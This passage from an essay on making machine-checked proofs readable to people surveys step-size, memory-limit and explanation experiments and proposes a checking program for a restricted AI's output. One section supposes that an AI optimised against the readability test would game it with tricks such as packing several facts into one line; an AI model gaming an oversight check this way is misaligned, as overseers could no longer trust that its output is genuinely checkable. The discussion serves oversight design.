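Simpler measures had already failed. An earlier study counted steps in two systems of formal logic, one of them based on the psychology of reasoning, and neither count was enough to explain the tutors' judgements. In a teaching system called EPGY, an automated prover had five seconds to check each step a student took. The prover accepted some very large steps and failed to confirm some trivial ones.

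The tutors never objected when a student used the same definition twice in one line, but they sometimes did when a student combined several different ones. Schiller and colleagues think this is because a person has to recall a definition only once to use it repeatedly. Davis's definition, by contrast, forbids using the same premise twice in one step but allows any number of different premises.

They then trained a program to imitate the tutors. For each step, it received the total number of uses, the number of different concepts, how many of these the student had used before, how many she had not, how many she had left unmentioned, the number of new assumptions, and the number of new subgoals. If both definitions were new to the student and she named neither, her line above gets the values 5, 2, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 0, in that order.

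The training set had 47 correct steps. The tutors had judged eleven too coarse, one too detailed and the rest appropriate, so a program that called every step appropriate would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time. Each method was trained on nine tenths of the steps and tested on the rest, in rotation, until every step had been tested. A decision tree, which classifies a step through a short series of yes-or-no questions, got 13% wrong, or about six steps. A support vector machine, which is harder for people to interpret, got 6.4% wrong, or about three. That difference is too small to justify the more complicated method.

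The tree could shrink to a single question, and two such versions had about the same error rate. Under one, a step was too coarse if it used more than three definitions or theorems, counting repeats. Under the other, it was too coarse if it used more than one concept that the student had not used before. Either rule would reject the student's line that used definitions or theorems five times. Neither rule depended on whether the student had named her definitions, although in one exchange a tutor asked her to name them and was satisfied once she did.

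Because real students behave unpredictably, Schiller and Benzmüller later replaced them with a program in *Proof Granularity as an Empirical Problem?*. Students in the earlier dialogues had sometimes asked "Can I do it like that?", and such signs of doubt may have affected the tutor's rating. The program generated proof steps of random size, and a mathematician judged 135 of them. At one point in the proof about relations, the next line could reverse one of the two pairs, reverse both, or finish the argument. The mathematician called the first option, which uses a definition once, too small. The second, with two uses, was appropriate, and the third, with three, was too big.

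Two uses are therefore appropriate here and three are too many, but the rule from the 47 steps allows three. Schiller and Benzmüller planned to have two or three more experts judge the same kind of steps, because earlier experiments had suggested that tutors disagree about step size. A limit learned from one tutor may largely reflect that tutor's taste. They also used their approach to produce proofs, not only to judge them. *Granularity-Adaptive Proof Presentation* (Schiller and Benzmüller, 2009) describes a system that uses a learned model to present a proof at a chosen level of detail, which is close to what a restricted AI would have to do.

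### How well a simple solver predicts difficulty

A program might also predict difficulty by doing the task the way a person would and recording how hard it was. Nobody seems to have tested this on proofs at close to the scale possible with Sudoku.

Pelánek (2014), in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, took solving times from two websites. One supplied 1,089 puzzles with an average of 131 solvers each, and the other supplied 731 puzzles with an average of 1,307. His simulated player knew only two techniques. It could fill a cell when only one digit was possible there, or when a row, column or box had only one place left for a digit. When neither worked, it tried every wrong digit in each empty cell and counted the simple steps needed to reach a contradiction. It then filled the cell with the lowest total. The model used no numbers from experiments on people.

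The sum of these totals for a whole puzzle correlated with the average solving time at 0.68 on the first site and 0.83 on the second, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of digits printed in the grid correlated at only 0.25 and 0.27. Programs that solve puzzles by systematic trial and error predicted solving time no better than the digit count, since people don't solve puzzles this way.

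Among puzzles that need only the two simple techniques, some still took people more than twice as long as others. Pelánek found that part of the reason was the number of places where the player could make progress. A puzzle that offers ten possible next moves is easier than one that offers two. Combining the two measures raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.88, and adding two ratings designed for Sudoku raised them to 0.84 and 0.95. He needed people's solving times to set the weights in these combinations, and he checked the results on other puzzles.

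The results are encouraging for a designer who has little data about people, but the model depends on someone knowing which techniques count as simple. This was easy for Sudoku and harder for Nurikabe, another grid puzzle, on which Pelánek's preliminary model reached a correlation of 0.8. He reached 0.9 on Nurikabe with a method that left out human reasoning and instead measured how quickly the solution stopped being unique as he removed rules.

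A correlation also ranks puzzles by difficulty without showing which are too hard. Players on the first site took 8 minutes on average and those on the second took 23, probably because the first attracted more experts. Pelánek's measures ranked in the same order on both sites, but no single time limit would have suited both groups. Similarly, a designer could use a solver to find which of two proof steps is harder, but would still have to test some readers to decide whether either is too hard.

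Most of the effort in Sudoku also goes into finding the next move, but the writer of a proof has already done that for the reader. She only has to find the earlier lines that justify each step, and the writer can cite them. If every line has these citations, the number of possible moves should matter much less to her than to a Sudoku player. Of Pelánek's two measures, the difficulty of each step should therefore be more useful for proofs.

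### When smaller steps stop helping

Research on tutoring suggests that making steps shorter brings little benefit beyond a certain point. In 2011, Kurt VanLehn of Arizona State University reviewed experiments on human and computer tutors. He sorted the computer tutors by how much reasoning a student did between the tutor's responses. An answer-based tutor responds only to the final answer, a step-based tutor responds to each line of the solution, and a substep-based tutor also discusses the reasoning within a line. A human tutor can go into as much detail as she likes.

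Before the review, many researchers believed that the benefit rose steeply as the steps got smaller, to about 1 standard deviation for step-based programs and 2 for human tutors. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives VanLehn's results, all in comparison with no tutoring:

| Kind of tutoring | Average benefit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Answer-based program | 0.31 |
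| Step-based program | 0.76 |
| Human tutor | 0.79 |

VanLehn treated substep-based tutoring programs as no better than step-based ones. Responding to each line instead of only to the answer produced the big gain, and responding in finer detail added almost nothing, a pattern researchers call the interaction plateau. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) pooled 50 evaluations and found a similar median benefit of 0.66 standard deviations over ordinary teaching, though the benefit depended a good deal on whether the evaluations used the researchers' own tests or standardised ones.

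The plateau doesn't give a designer a number, because a "step" in this research is not a fixed amount of reasoning. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* says that convention or the teaching materials define the steps of a task. In a program that gives the student a form to fill in, each blank is a step. The comparison shows that the lines teachers normally ask students to write are about small enough. But those students write the steps themselves and get a response, so the comparison is indirect evidence about people who read a finished proof. Readers can't ask a tutor about a puzzling line, so they may need slightly smaller steps than students who can.

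### What each method needs from people

The methods differ most in how much designers must learn about people and how much of that information the AI receives.

| Method | Data from people | What the AI receives |
|---|---|---|
| Davis's definition | None | The rule that each universal premise counts once |
| Simulated solver, as in Pelánek | Solving times, to set weights and a cutoff | A list of simple techniques and a few numbers |
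| Horridge's complexity score | Answers from OWL users, to test the score | A list of features with weights |
| Nguyen's rule scores | Many people's answers on each of about fifty rules | About fifty percentages |
| Tutors' judgements, as in Schiller and colleagues | 47 rated steps | One threshold, or a whole trained classifier |

The last method resembles the training on human ratings that the designers of a restricted AI want to avoid. But they can do the training in a separate program and copy only the result into the AI. If the result is "no more than three uses of a definition or theorem per line", the AI receives one number about tutors. A support vector machine would give it more information about them and, on this evidence, would judge about three more steps in 47 correctly. Nguyen's scores take the most work to collect and are specific to OWL, so somebody would have to repeat the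 tests for other kinds of reasoning and for readers with different training.

Davis's definition takes little effort to apply, but it accepts the film example as a single step and rejects a chain of ten inequalities. A better starting point for a proof system would be the one-line rules from the tutoring study: at most three uses of library facts in a line, at most one of them new to the reader, and the name of each fact beside the line. Designers could count a chain of inequalities as one use, since the tutors tolerated repeated use of a definition. The number three comes from students working on one topic in elementary mathematics, so designers should test it on their own readers. If they can't, two would be safer for newcomers, though experienced readers would have to read more lines than they need.

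## Combining the parameters into a test a machine can run

Most lines of a proof follow from a few earlier ones. If we draw an arrow from each line to the lines it depends on, the proof becomes a graph. A program can test the graph by counting, and the only information it needs about the reader is the parameters.

One example is a proof that the square of any odd number is one more than a multiple of 8, as in 5² = 25 = 3 × 8 + 1.

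| Line | Statement | Lines it uses | Library facts it uses | Live items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n is odd | none | none | 1 |
| 2 | n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k | 1 | definition of "odd" | 2 |
| 3 | n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1 | 2 | multiplying out, factoring | 2 |
| 4 | k(k + 1) is even | 2 | one of two neighbouring whole numbers is even, a multiple of an even number is even | 3 |
| 5 | 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8 | 4 | definition of "even" | 3 |
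| 6 | n² is one more than a multiple of 8 | 3, 5 | none | 3 |

The live items at a given line are the statements a reader must have in mind there: the line itself, the earlier lines it uses, and any other earlier lines she will need later. At line 5, she needs line 4 to follow the step and will need line 3 to follow line 6, so she has three live items, counting line 5.

### The conditions

Number the lines 1 to N, and write C(t) for the set of earlier lines that line t uses. The earlier lines that are live at line t are

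V(t) = {i < t : i is in C(j) for some j ≥ t}.

An output passes if it meets five conditions, the first four of them at every line t:

1. Line t uses at most p earlier lines, so |C(t)| ≤ p.
2. Line t uses at most s library facts, counting repeats, and at most one of them is new to the reader.
3. Every term in line t is in the library, or an earlier line defines it.
4. There are at most w live items, so |V(t)| + 1 ≤ w.
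5. The output has at most M lines, so N ≤ M.

Research on people suggests s = 3, with w = 3 for adults reading outside their specialty and w = 4 for trained readers. The proof about odd numbers passes with w = 3.

The limit on premises matters only when readers may look back at earlier lines instead of remembering them. If they must remember them, the limit of four live items already caps a step at three premises, because every line that line t uses is also live.

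A reader who met a term a page ago still has to work to recall it, so the test should account for new definitions. The simplest way is to treat each definition as a line of the proof that every line using the term must cite. The term then counts as one live item until its last use. But a proof with four definitions in constant use could never pass, so the program eventually has to treat a term as learned. Nobody seems to have measured how many uses a reader of proofs needs to learn a term, so designers would have to guess.

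### Running the check

The program works through the output as follows:

1. Run a proof checker such as Lean on each line, giving it only the lines and facts that the line cites. Without this, a system could pass by leaving out citations.
2. Read from the top. At each line, confirm that the cited lines come earlier, and count them and the library facts.
3. Look up each term in the library and in a running list of new definitions. When a line defines a term, add it to the list.
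4. For each line, record the last line that uses it.
5. Read from the top again with a running total. On reaching line t, add one and compare the total with w. Then subtract one for every line that the reader no longer needs after line t.
6. Compare the number of lines with M.
7. If any condition fails, report which one, and where.

The test takes two passes through the text, not counting the proof checker's work. An engineering design could come with an argument in the same format, but no program could confirm most of its steps, so the graph would show only the dependencies that the system declared.

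### Live items as a pebbling game

Computer scientists study memory needs of this kind with a pebble game on a graph. A player may put a pebble on a line once all the lines it depends on have pebbles, may remove a pebble at any time, and wins by putting one on the last line. *On the Relative Strength of Pebbling and Resolution* (2010) describes the fewest pebbles needed to win as the memory a computation requires. Here, a pebble on a line means the reader has that line in mind.

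Suppose a proof bounds the error from each of a calculation's eight stages, and its last line bounds the total error. If the proof keeps a running total, the reader holds three items in mind at a time (the total so far, the next bound and the new total), however many stages there are.

The other way is to add the bounds in pairs, then add the pair totals, and then add the totals of the two halves. When the reader adds the seventh and eighth bounds, she needs five values at once: those two bounds, their sum, the total of the first four, and the total of the fifth and sixth. Both versions have 15 lines, and every addition uses two earlier lines, so they get the same result under any limit on length or on premises per line.

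No other order of reading gets the paired version below five items held in mind at once. Consider the routes from each of the eight bounds up to the final line, and call a route clear if the reader remembers nothing on it. Every route is clear at the start, and none is clear at the end, because the final line is on all of them. At the last moment when some route is clear, her next move must be to take in the bound at the bottom of that route, because she can't accept a line higher up without remembering the one below it. Three other branches join the route on its way up, and she must already remember something in each, or another route would still be clear. Together with the bound, that makes at least four items. If she has exactly four, dropping one would clear a route again, so the next line she reads makes five.

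In general, combining 2ʰ facts in pairs takes h + 2 live items, so a limit of four allows only four facts. A running total works for sums because we can add numbers in any order, but many proofs are less flexible. If two facts give one lemma, two others give a second, and the theorem needs both lemmas, the system can't add the facts to a running result one at a time without finding a different argument.

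Even when the argument is fixed, the system can choose the order of the lines. *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* uses a 17-line proof that the inverse of a product is the product of the inverses. Its lines can be arranged in 359,598 orders that keep each line after the ones it depends on. In the paper's starting order, only one line uses the line just before it, compared with twelve in the best orders.

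Different measures of a good order also conflict. A line needs a label when some line other than the next one uses it. No order with the minimum of three labels also has the smallest total distance between lines and their uses. Orders that keep the longest such distance down to five lines need at least six labels. Designers must decide which measure comes first. In a test with a fixed live-item limit, the natural choice is to meet that limit first and then shorten the distances.

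### Looking back at the page

A player who removes a pebble has to work out that line again before using it, but a reader can look back at the page. *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (Nordström, 2013) surveys a model partway between the two. The prover can copy the starting assumptions from a read-only tape into working memory as often as needed. It loses any derived line it erases, while a reader can still find derived lines on the page.

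Looking back takes time and may make the reader lose her place, so the program should also count look-backs. Without these drawbacks, she would need only the lines that the current step uses, and the live-item condition would reduce to the limit on premises.

In the paired version of the eight bounds, suppose the reader forgets the total for the first four bounds and looks it up when she reaches the last line. The most items she holds in mind at once then falls from five to four. If she also looks up two smaller totals, it falls to three. Designers could set a window of, say, five lines. A line that the reader needs again within the window counts as live. If she needs it after that, the use counts as a look-back, and the citing line has to name or restate the earlier line. By that rule the paired version has one look-back and at most four live items at once, because the reader needs the total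 for the first four bounds again eight lines later and the other totals within four lines.

### How a tight memory limit lengthens proofs

Without look-backs, a strict limit can make a proof many times longer. Imagine a proof made of two lists of 100 lines. In list A, each line follows from the one before. In list B, each line follows from the one before and from a line of list A, starting with A's last line and ending with its first. On paper the proof has 200 lines, and the reader looks back 99 times.

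If she can't look back and can remember only three items, the proof has to derive list A again for each line of list B. That takes 100 lines, then 99, then 98, and so on, for a total of 5,050. The 100 lines of list B bring the proof to 5,150 lines.

Ben-Sasson and Nordström (2010), in *Understanding Space in Proof Complexity*, proved that such growth is sometimes unavoidable. They studied resolution, a simple proof system in which every line joins basic statements with "or". They picture a proof on a blackboard. At each step, someone copies a starting assumption onto the board, writes a conclusion that follows from the lines already there, or erases a line. The proof's length is the total number of lines written, and its space is the largest number of lines on the board at once.

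For one family of problems, a proof limited to s lines of memory, where s is at most about the square root of the problem's size n, must be about (n/s)² long. Halving the memory therefore quadruples the length. A second family has some proofs that need very little memory and others whose length is only proportional to n, but the length of any proof that uses much less memory than those short ones grows faster than any fixed power of n. In a third family, the growth is exponential.

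These problems have short proofs and proofs that need little memory, but no short proof that needs little memory. So a designer could set a reasonable length limit and a reasonable memory limit, confirm that each can be met on its own, and still find that no proof meets both.

Loosening the limit on step length wouldn't help, because the results hold even if a single step can reach any conclusion that follows from what is on the board, as long as each line is still an "or" statement.

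Ben-Sasson and Nordström built these problems out of pebble games. A formula states that the bottom points of a graph are true, that a point is true if the ones below it are, and that the top point is false. These formulas sometimes have shortcuts that bypass the graph. To remove the shortcuts, they replaced each statement with a combination of several new ones, such as "exactly one of these two is true". They could then turn any proof of the new formula into a way of pebbling the graph that takes about as much time and memory.

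These formulas were designed to be hard, and the memory limits in the theorems mostly grow with the size of the problem, whereas a reader's limit stays at about four. There is no evidence that ordinary mathematics behaves this badly. In the blackboard model, copying a starting assumption again adds only one line, but a prover that has erased an intermediate result has to derive it again. A reader with the page in front of her can look back at the result instead. Designers should therefore limit look-backs rather than ban them, because a ban would push the system to prove the same lemma again whenever the reader might have forgotten it.

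The same paper also measures space by the number of symbols on the board, because counting lines ignores how much each line contains. In ordinary proofs, a system could join three facts with "and" and present them as one item, so the program should split such lines and count each part.

### Proof systems with a human memory limit

Claes Strannegård and his colleagues in Gothenburg built proof systems with explicit memory limits and compared them with people. *Reasoning Processes in Propositional Logic* (Strannegård, Ulfsbäcker and colleagues, 2010) reports the first experiment, in which eight computer science students saw 80 formulas made from words such as "and", "or" and "not". They had 45 seconds to decide whether each formula was true whatever the truth of its parts. The length of the shortest proof in the researchers' system correlated with response time at 0.89 for formulas that were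 always true and 0.87 for the others.

The second experiment added "all" and "some". Strannegård, Engström and colleagues (2013), in *Reasoning About Truth in First-Order Logic*, showed ten computer science students 50 drawings of three or four coloured points with arrows between them. For each drawing, the students had to decide whether a sentence such as "some point has no arrow to a blue point" was true.

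A proof in their system is a series of goals that starts with the sentence and ends with "true" or "false". No goal may be longer than eight units, where an atomic statement or a "not" counts as one and an "all" or "some" as two. Any part of the sentence the reader hasn't looked at yet goes in a closed box, which counts as one unit however long its contents are. If the sentence is "true or A", the reader can finish the proof without opening A, even if A is very long. A program then searched for the shortest and smallest proofs within these limits.

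| Measure | Correlation with response time, true sentences | Correlation with response time, false sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Number of times "all" and "some" appear | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Smallest memory limit that allows a proof | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Number of steps in the shortest proof | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total length of all goals in the smallest proof | 0.54 | 0.76 |

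The proof measures did better than sentence length, but counting "all" and "some" did nearly as well for false sentences. With 24 true sentences and 26 false ones, differences of a few hundredths mean little. The correlations are also well below those of the first experiment.

None of this predicted mistakes well. The total length of the goals correlated with accuracy at only −0.24 for true sentences and 0.07 for false ones. The number of negations correlated more strongly for false sentences, at −0.56. A few students made mistakes unrelated to memory, wrongly assuming that x and y had to stand for different points. Strannegård and colleagues therefore offer some evidence that a count of this kind predicts how long a reader will take, but a designer who wants readers to catch errors needs other evidence.

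Their best measure adds up the load over the whole proof instead of taking its highest point. The checking program can similarly add up the live items at every line. For the eight error bounds, this sum is 36 for the running-total version and 46 for the paired version. Two proofs that stay under the limit can have quite different sums, so the sum could help a system choose between them.

### A limit on total length

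An output can meet the first four conditions on every line and still be far too long to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that although nobody can write down exactly what makes an explanation interpretable, it must at least be short, because people can read and remember only a limited amount.

The weights of an AI model describe its behaviour completely, but even a small model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. An adult reading non-fiction at 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take around fourteen years.

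One objection to the length limit is that a long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. Suzuki and Wang answer that a regular text always has a short equivalent, here a one-line program. For proofs, this means that a thousand nearly identical cases should become one general lemma, and the length limit gives the system a reason to look for it. But the system may not find the lemma, and if the cases are irregular, there may not be one.

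The limit on a proof's length should start from the time a reader is willing to spend checking it. If she gives a proof forty hours and needs two minutes for each line, the limit is 1,200 lines. I made up the two-minute figure, so designers would have to time readers on real lines. Reading speed would set the limit too high, because at 238 words a minute she could read 571,000 words in forty hours, and nobody checks a proof at anything like that speed.

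A stricter limit on step length also makes the limit on proof length harder to meet. A proof that uses library facts 3,000 times needs at least 1,000 lines if each line may use up to three, and at least 1,500 if each may use up to two. With a limit of 1,200 lines, the proof could pass if three facts are allowed per line but would fail if only two are.

### Three places to put the test

Designers could put the test inside the AI's objective, so that the system searches for proofs that pass. The system can then change the argument itself, for example by looking for a proof that works with a running total instead of pairs. But the AI would be optimising against a model of its reader, which Kumar and Garrabrant warned about, though this model is very simple. It would be rewarded for anything that lowers the counts, including tricks such as packing several facts into one line.

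Alternatively, a separate filter could run the test and discard whatever fails, while the AI aims only at correct proofs. This puts much less pressure on the AI but could waste a lot of work. If each line of a 200-line proof has a 98% chance of passing, independently of the others, the whole proof passes about once in 57 attempts. At 95% per line, it passes about once in 28,500. Picking one output in 57 applies less than six bits of selection, which leaves little room to optimize for misleading proofs, provided that nobody trains the AI on the filter's verdicts. Training on them would bring back much of the pressure of making the test an objective, and would teach the AI something about its readers.

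A third option is a separate program that rewrites correct proofs. It reorders lines, splits steps, restates distant results and adds definitions, and the proof checker confirms that the proof is still valid after each change. The prover doesn't need the parameters, and the rewriter can be an ordinary program that people can inspect.

The rewriter will not always find the best order. *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* proves that finding the order in which the most lines use the line just before them is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every long proof. The tools that reorder Mizar proofs therefore use greedy methods, which make the best choice available at each point. That seems good enough here, because the rewriter only has to find an order that passes the test.

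Deleting lines is riskier. Mizar includes a tool that finds steps the checker doesn't require, but its developers let the author decide whether to remove them, because such a step can be crucial to a person's understanding of the proof. A rewriter that merges steps automatically works without an author's judgment, so it should delete a step only when the length limit requires it.

The rewriter also can't find a new argument. If a proof depends on combining sixteen lemmas in pairs, the rewriter can add look-backs but can't remove the need for them. It seems best to run a rewriter and then a filter, and to keep the prover away from both. Putting the test in the prover's objective would produce more passing proofs, but it would defeat much of the purpose of building a restricted AI.

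### When nothing passes

Some theorems will have no proof that passes, because every proof is too long or needs too many facts at once. The program can't recognise these cases because there are far too many possible outputs to try, even though the finite library and the limits on line and proof length make their number finite. It can only report that the search ran out of time and which condition failed most often.

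Designers should decide in advance which limits to relax, and in what order. They should relax the limits on length and look-backs first, since a longer proof or an extra look-back mostly takes the reader more time. If a step is too big or uses a term she doesn't know, she may not be able to follow it however long she spends on it.

The system can next try to extend the library by writing a separate text that teaches a lemma or a definition and passes the test by itself. Once the reader has learned the lemma or definition, the main proof can use it as one fact. This works only if she has learned it, so somebody has to check, for instance with exercises.

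If that fails too, the system could give a readable outline and clearly mark the lemmas that have only a machine-checked proof. Suzuki and Wang recommend something similar for explanations of AI systems. They prove that no short explanation of an AI that performs well in a complex environment can be completely faithful to its behaviour, and conclude that people should explain the parts that matter and accept the gaps. Mathematical proofs have an advantage here, because Lean can guarantee that the parts nobody reads are correct, provided that people have read the formal statements of the lemmas.

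An engineering design has no such guarantee. If the argument for a bridge fails the test, engineers have no program that can confirm the unreadable part, so the safe choice is to reject the design. The pressure to make an exception will be greatest when the design looks very good, which is when Kumar and Garrabrant's engineers most needed an independent check.

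## Experiments on explanations kept within simple limits

The idea that a program should stay within the limits of the people who work with it goes back at least to the 1970s. Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher in Edinburgh, argued for it after a chess demonstration. He wrote about the ending in which one player has a king and queen and the other has a king and rook. The player with the queen can win from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters can normally do so against any human opponent.

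Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had calculated the best move for both sides in every position of this ending and stored the results in a table of about 4 million entries. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen's side against the table. According to Michie's account, which Van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the masters tried many times but could not win. They then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but nobody could tell them because the table held only positions and moves.

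### The human window

If Thompson had printed his table like a telephone directory, any player could have looked up her position and found the best move without knowing why it was best. Michie described the table as executable by people but not intelligible to them. A player could instead start from the rules of chess and work through every move and reply until the game ends. Michie described this full search as intelligible but not executable. It is easy to understand, but most positions are too far from the end for anyone to carry it out in their head.

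Other programs lie between these extremes. A programmer can replace thousands of entries that recommend the same move with one rule about what those positions have in common. She can also divide the ending into smaller goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and have the program look only far enough ahead to reach the next one. Michie took this approach in his Advice Language system. His "human window" is the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out. A limit on total length would exclude Thompson's table, and a limit on live items would exclude the full search, so a test with both limits would select much the same range.

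Michie's practical worry was whether people could supervise programs. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to override the computer if something was about to go wrong. The operators couldn't understand what the line was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the system was running well, and after they learned not to, they failed to intervene when they should have. Michie thought this happened because people usually can't monitor a program written only for performance.

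Van Emden and Vellino argue that programs in the middle of the range also tend to use computing resources most efficiently. Adding memory to a slow program speeds it up a great deal at first and then less and less, and compressing a huge table brings similarly diminishing returns. On a computer with little memory and a slow processor, the best program is therefore likely to use rules and goals. Such hardware limits would favor readable output, but van Emden and Vellino point out that even the cheapest computers on the market can now hold the whole table.

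Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, treated intelligibility to the user as an aim of machine learning, alongside accuracy and speed. Later in the 1980s he proposed a demanding standard, "ultra-strong" machine learning, which requires a program to teach people what it has learned so that they perform measurably better. This standard is useful for readable output because it depends on what people can do after reading, rather than on whether they feel they have understood.

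Chess experts had struggled to follow the large decision trees that a learning program produced for chess endings, so in the 1990s Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton built a system that allowed at most seven plus or minus two rules in any definition. They took this number from Miller's work on memory. It seems to have been a sensible guess, but they did not derive it from tests of people reading rules.

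### Putting numbers on the window

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) defined a "cognitive window" by two limits. They used noughts and crosses, for which a program had learned a winning strategy. The strategy relies on pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
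- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Once your opponent has blocked it, you should be able to win in two.

The limit on learning assumes that people learn a strategy by searching through possible ones. Suppose each line of the strategy must follow one of m templates, and each template has a conclusion and at most j conditions, each of which can be any of p terms. One line can then take m × p^(1+j) forms, and a strategy of n lines can take

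mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

forms. In this game there are four templates, two terms and at most two conditions, so a single line has 4 × 2³ = 32 possible forms. A strategy of two lines has 1,024, one of four lines has about a million, and the three-move strategy, which has seven lines, has about 34 billion. For a given group of people, the researchers set the limit at the number of forms for the longest strategy that everyone in the group can understand. They predicted that an explanation above the limit would do harm, meaning that people who studied it would perform worse than people who saw only examples.

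Within one game, m, p and j stay the same, so the formula just sets a maximum number of lines.

The other limit concerns the effort of using a strategy. Ai and colleagues write out the statements a person has to go through and count the symbols in them. A board costs 10, for its nine squares and a name. Finding a legal move from a given board then costs 34:

| Statement | Count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
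| The question: which board can follow this one? | "move", the board, the unknown next board | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| The answer: this board can follow | "move", the board, the next board | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| The result, "true" | one symbol | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

An explanation is predicted to help only if using it takes less effort than solving the problem with the fewest basic ideas. The idea of a pair saves much effort in two-move and three-move wins, because the player can count pairs instead of imagining each reply. It saves none in a one-move win, where she only has to spot the line.

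A designer can calculate this cost without any data from people, which would suit a thin model, but it leaves out much of what people do. The cost of a board is 10 whether the player has never seen the game or recognises the position at a glance. Ai and colleagues also ignore the work within a basic idea, so counting the pairs on a board is one statement even though it means checking up to eight lines. Like the sums in Strannegård's experiments on logic, the cost is a total over the whole task, so it doesn't show whether any single moment is too demanding.

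### Trials with a disguised game

Ai and colleagues first tried ordinary noughts and crosses with three groups: undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They found no consistent effect of the explanations in any group. They thought that the adults knew the game too well to improve, and that the pupils had limited attention and received too much information.

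They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has the same structure. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, worked through nine training positions, and answered 15 more questions. During training, everyone found out which moves were right, and half of the participants also got an explanation in words and pictures, based on the program's strategy.

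Ninety people from Mechanical Turk took part. The analysis covers the 58 whose first score was within one standard deviation of the average, with 29 in each group.

| Kind of position | Predicted effect of explanations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | No benefit | No difference between the groups |
| Win in two moves | Benefit | People with explanations did better than those without (p = 0.028) |
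| Win in three moves | Harm | Scores fell after explanations (p = 0.005) |

All three results match the predictions. The loss is the more interesting of the two effects because most people would expect an accurate explanation to do no harm. But there are several reasons to be cautious.

With 29 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only large differences, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. It could easily have missed a real benefit for one-move wins, so finding none only weakly supports the prediction. Ai and colleagues also tested three kinds of position, which made a false positive more likely. If we correct for this by requiring p to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, the gain for two-move wins is no longer statistically significant, but the loss still is.

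The baseline for the loss is also unclear. The paper reports that the two groups started level on three-move wins and that the explained group's performance "reduced after receiving explanations". If this compares the group with its own earlier score, it doesn't show that the explanations caused the drop, because people may have got tired or confused by the last and hardest questions.

Dropping people with high or low first scores removed about a third of the participants. This makes some sense, since someone who already plays perfectly can't improve, but nobody knows whether the explanations would have helped or hurt the weakest participants, who most need the protection of a readability limit.

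The main weakness is how the researchers set the limits. They asked some participants to describe the strategy behind their own moves, and nobody gave a good description for a three-move win. From how much of that strategy people could describe, the researchers estimated that the Mechanical Turk group could take in two lines and students four. They then used these limits to explain why a seven-line strategy had done harm in the same experiment. A stricter test would estimate the limit from one group of people and predict how others would do. The data also can't show where the limit lies, because any number from two to six would have given the same predictions.

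A second group, of students at the University of Bamberg, was too small to be conclusive. Thirteen took part, and nine remained after the same selection, seven with explanations and two without. The students with explanations described the two-move strategy well in 9 of 23 answers, compared with 1 of 9 for those without. On Mechanical Turk, the figures were 2 of 37 with explanations and 1 of 33 without.

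### Teaching the smaller idea first

Lun Ai, Stephen Muggleton and Ute Schmid followed up with Johannes Langer in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), which varied the order in which people learned two ideas, merging and sorting. Participants arranged fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. Merging meant combining two rows that were already in order. Sorting meant putting a jumbled row in order, which is easier for someone who can merge.

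The researchers expected that learning to merge first would help people because it shortens the sorting method they have to learn next. With merging, the method takes three lines, with eight terms available to write them. Without it, the method takes five lines, with six terms available. The paper measures the number of possible methods by raising the number of terms to the power of the number of lines, which gives 8³ = 512 with merging and 6⁵ = 7,776 without. Learning to merge therefore leaves the learner with far fewer possible methods to consider, even though she has more terms to choose from.

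The analysis included only the 79 of 124 Mechanical Turk participants whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. They formed four groups of about twenty, based on which idea they learned first and whether they saw explanations of merging. People who learned merging first did better on the final sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations made no measurable difference to merging or sorting scores.

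This is the clearest result from either study, but the order of the lessons may have helped in another way. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had worked on merging in between. The researchers acknowledge that people may remember recent material better, but argue that better recall alone wouldn't explain why participants also changed their methods. For example, among the twenty people who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort, an efficient method based on merging, rose from two to nine. However, the researchers matched people's comparisons against 24 sorting methods and then examined the ones whose use had grown, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

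The theory predicted that the explanations of merging wouldn't help, because they were no simpler to use than the obvious method. The study didn't include an explanation that exceeded the learning limit, so it didn't retest whether such explanations do harm. The result agrees with classroom research on teaching the parts of a complex subject first. It gives designers some reason to have a system prove a lemma and let the reader use it before the main theorem, rather than explain everything at once.

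### What slows readers of rules

Larger experiments by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied one feature of an explanation at a time. The explanations were sets of rules that a computer had supposedly learned about aliens. In one version, the rules used the weather and an alien's mood to predict which food he would like (for example, a calm alien wants spices). In the other, they predicted which medicine suited his symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

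In each question, people had to predict the computer's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or decide whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers told them to put accuracy before speed.

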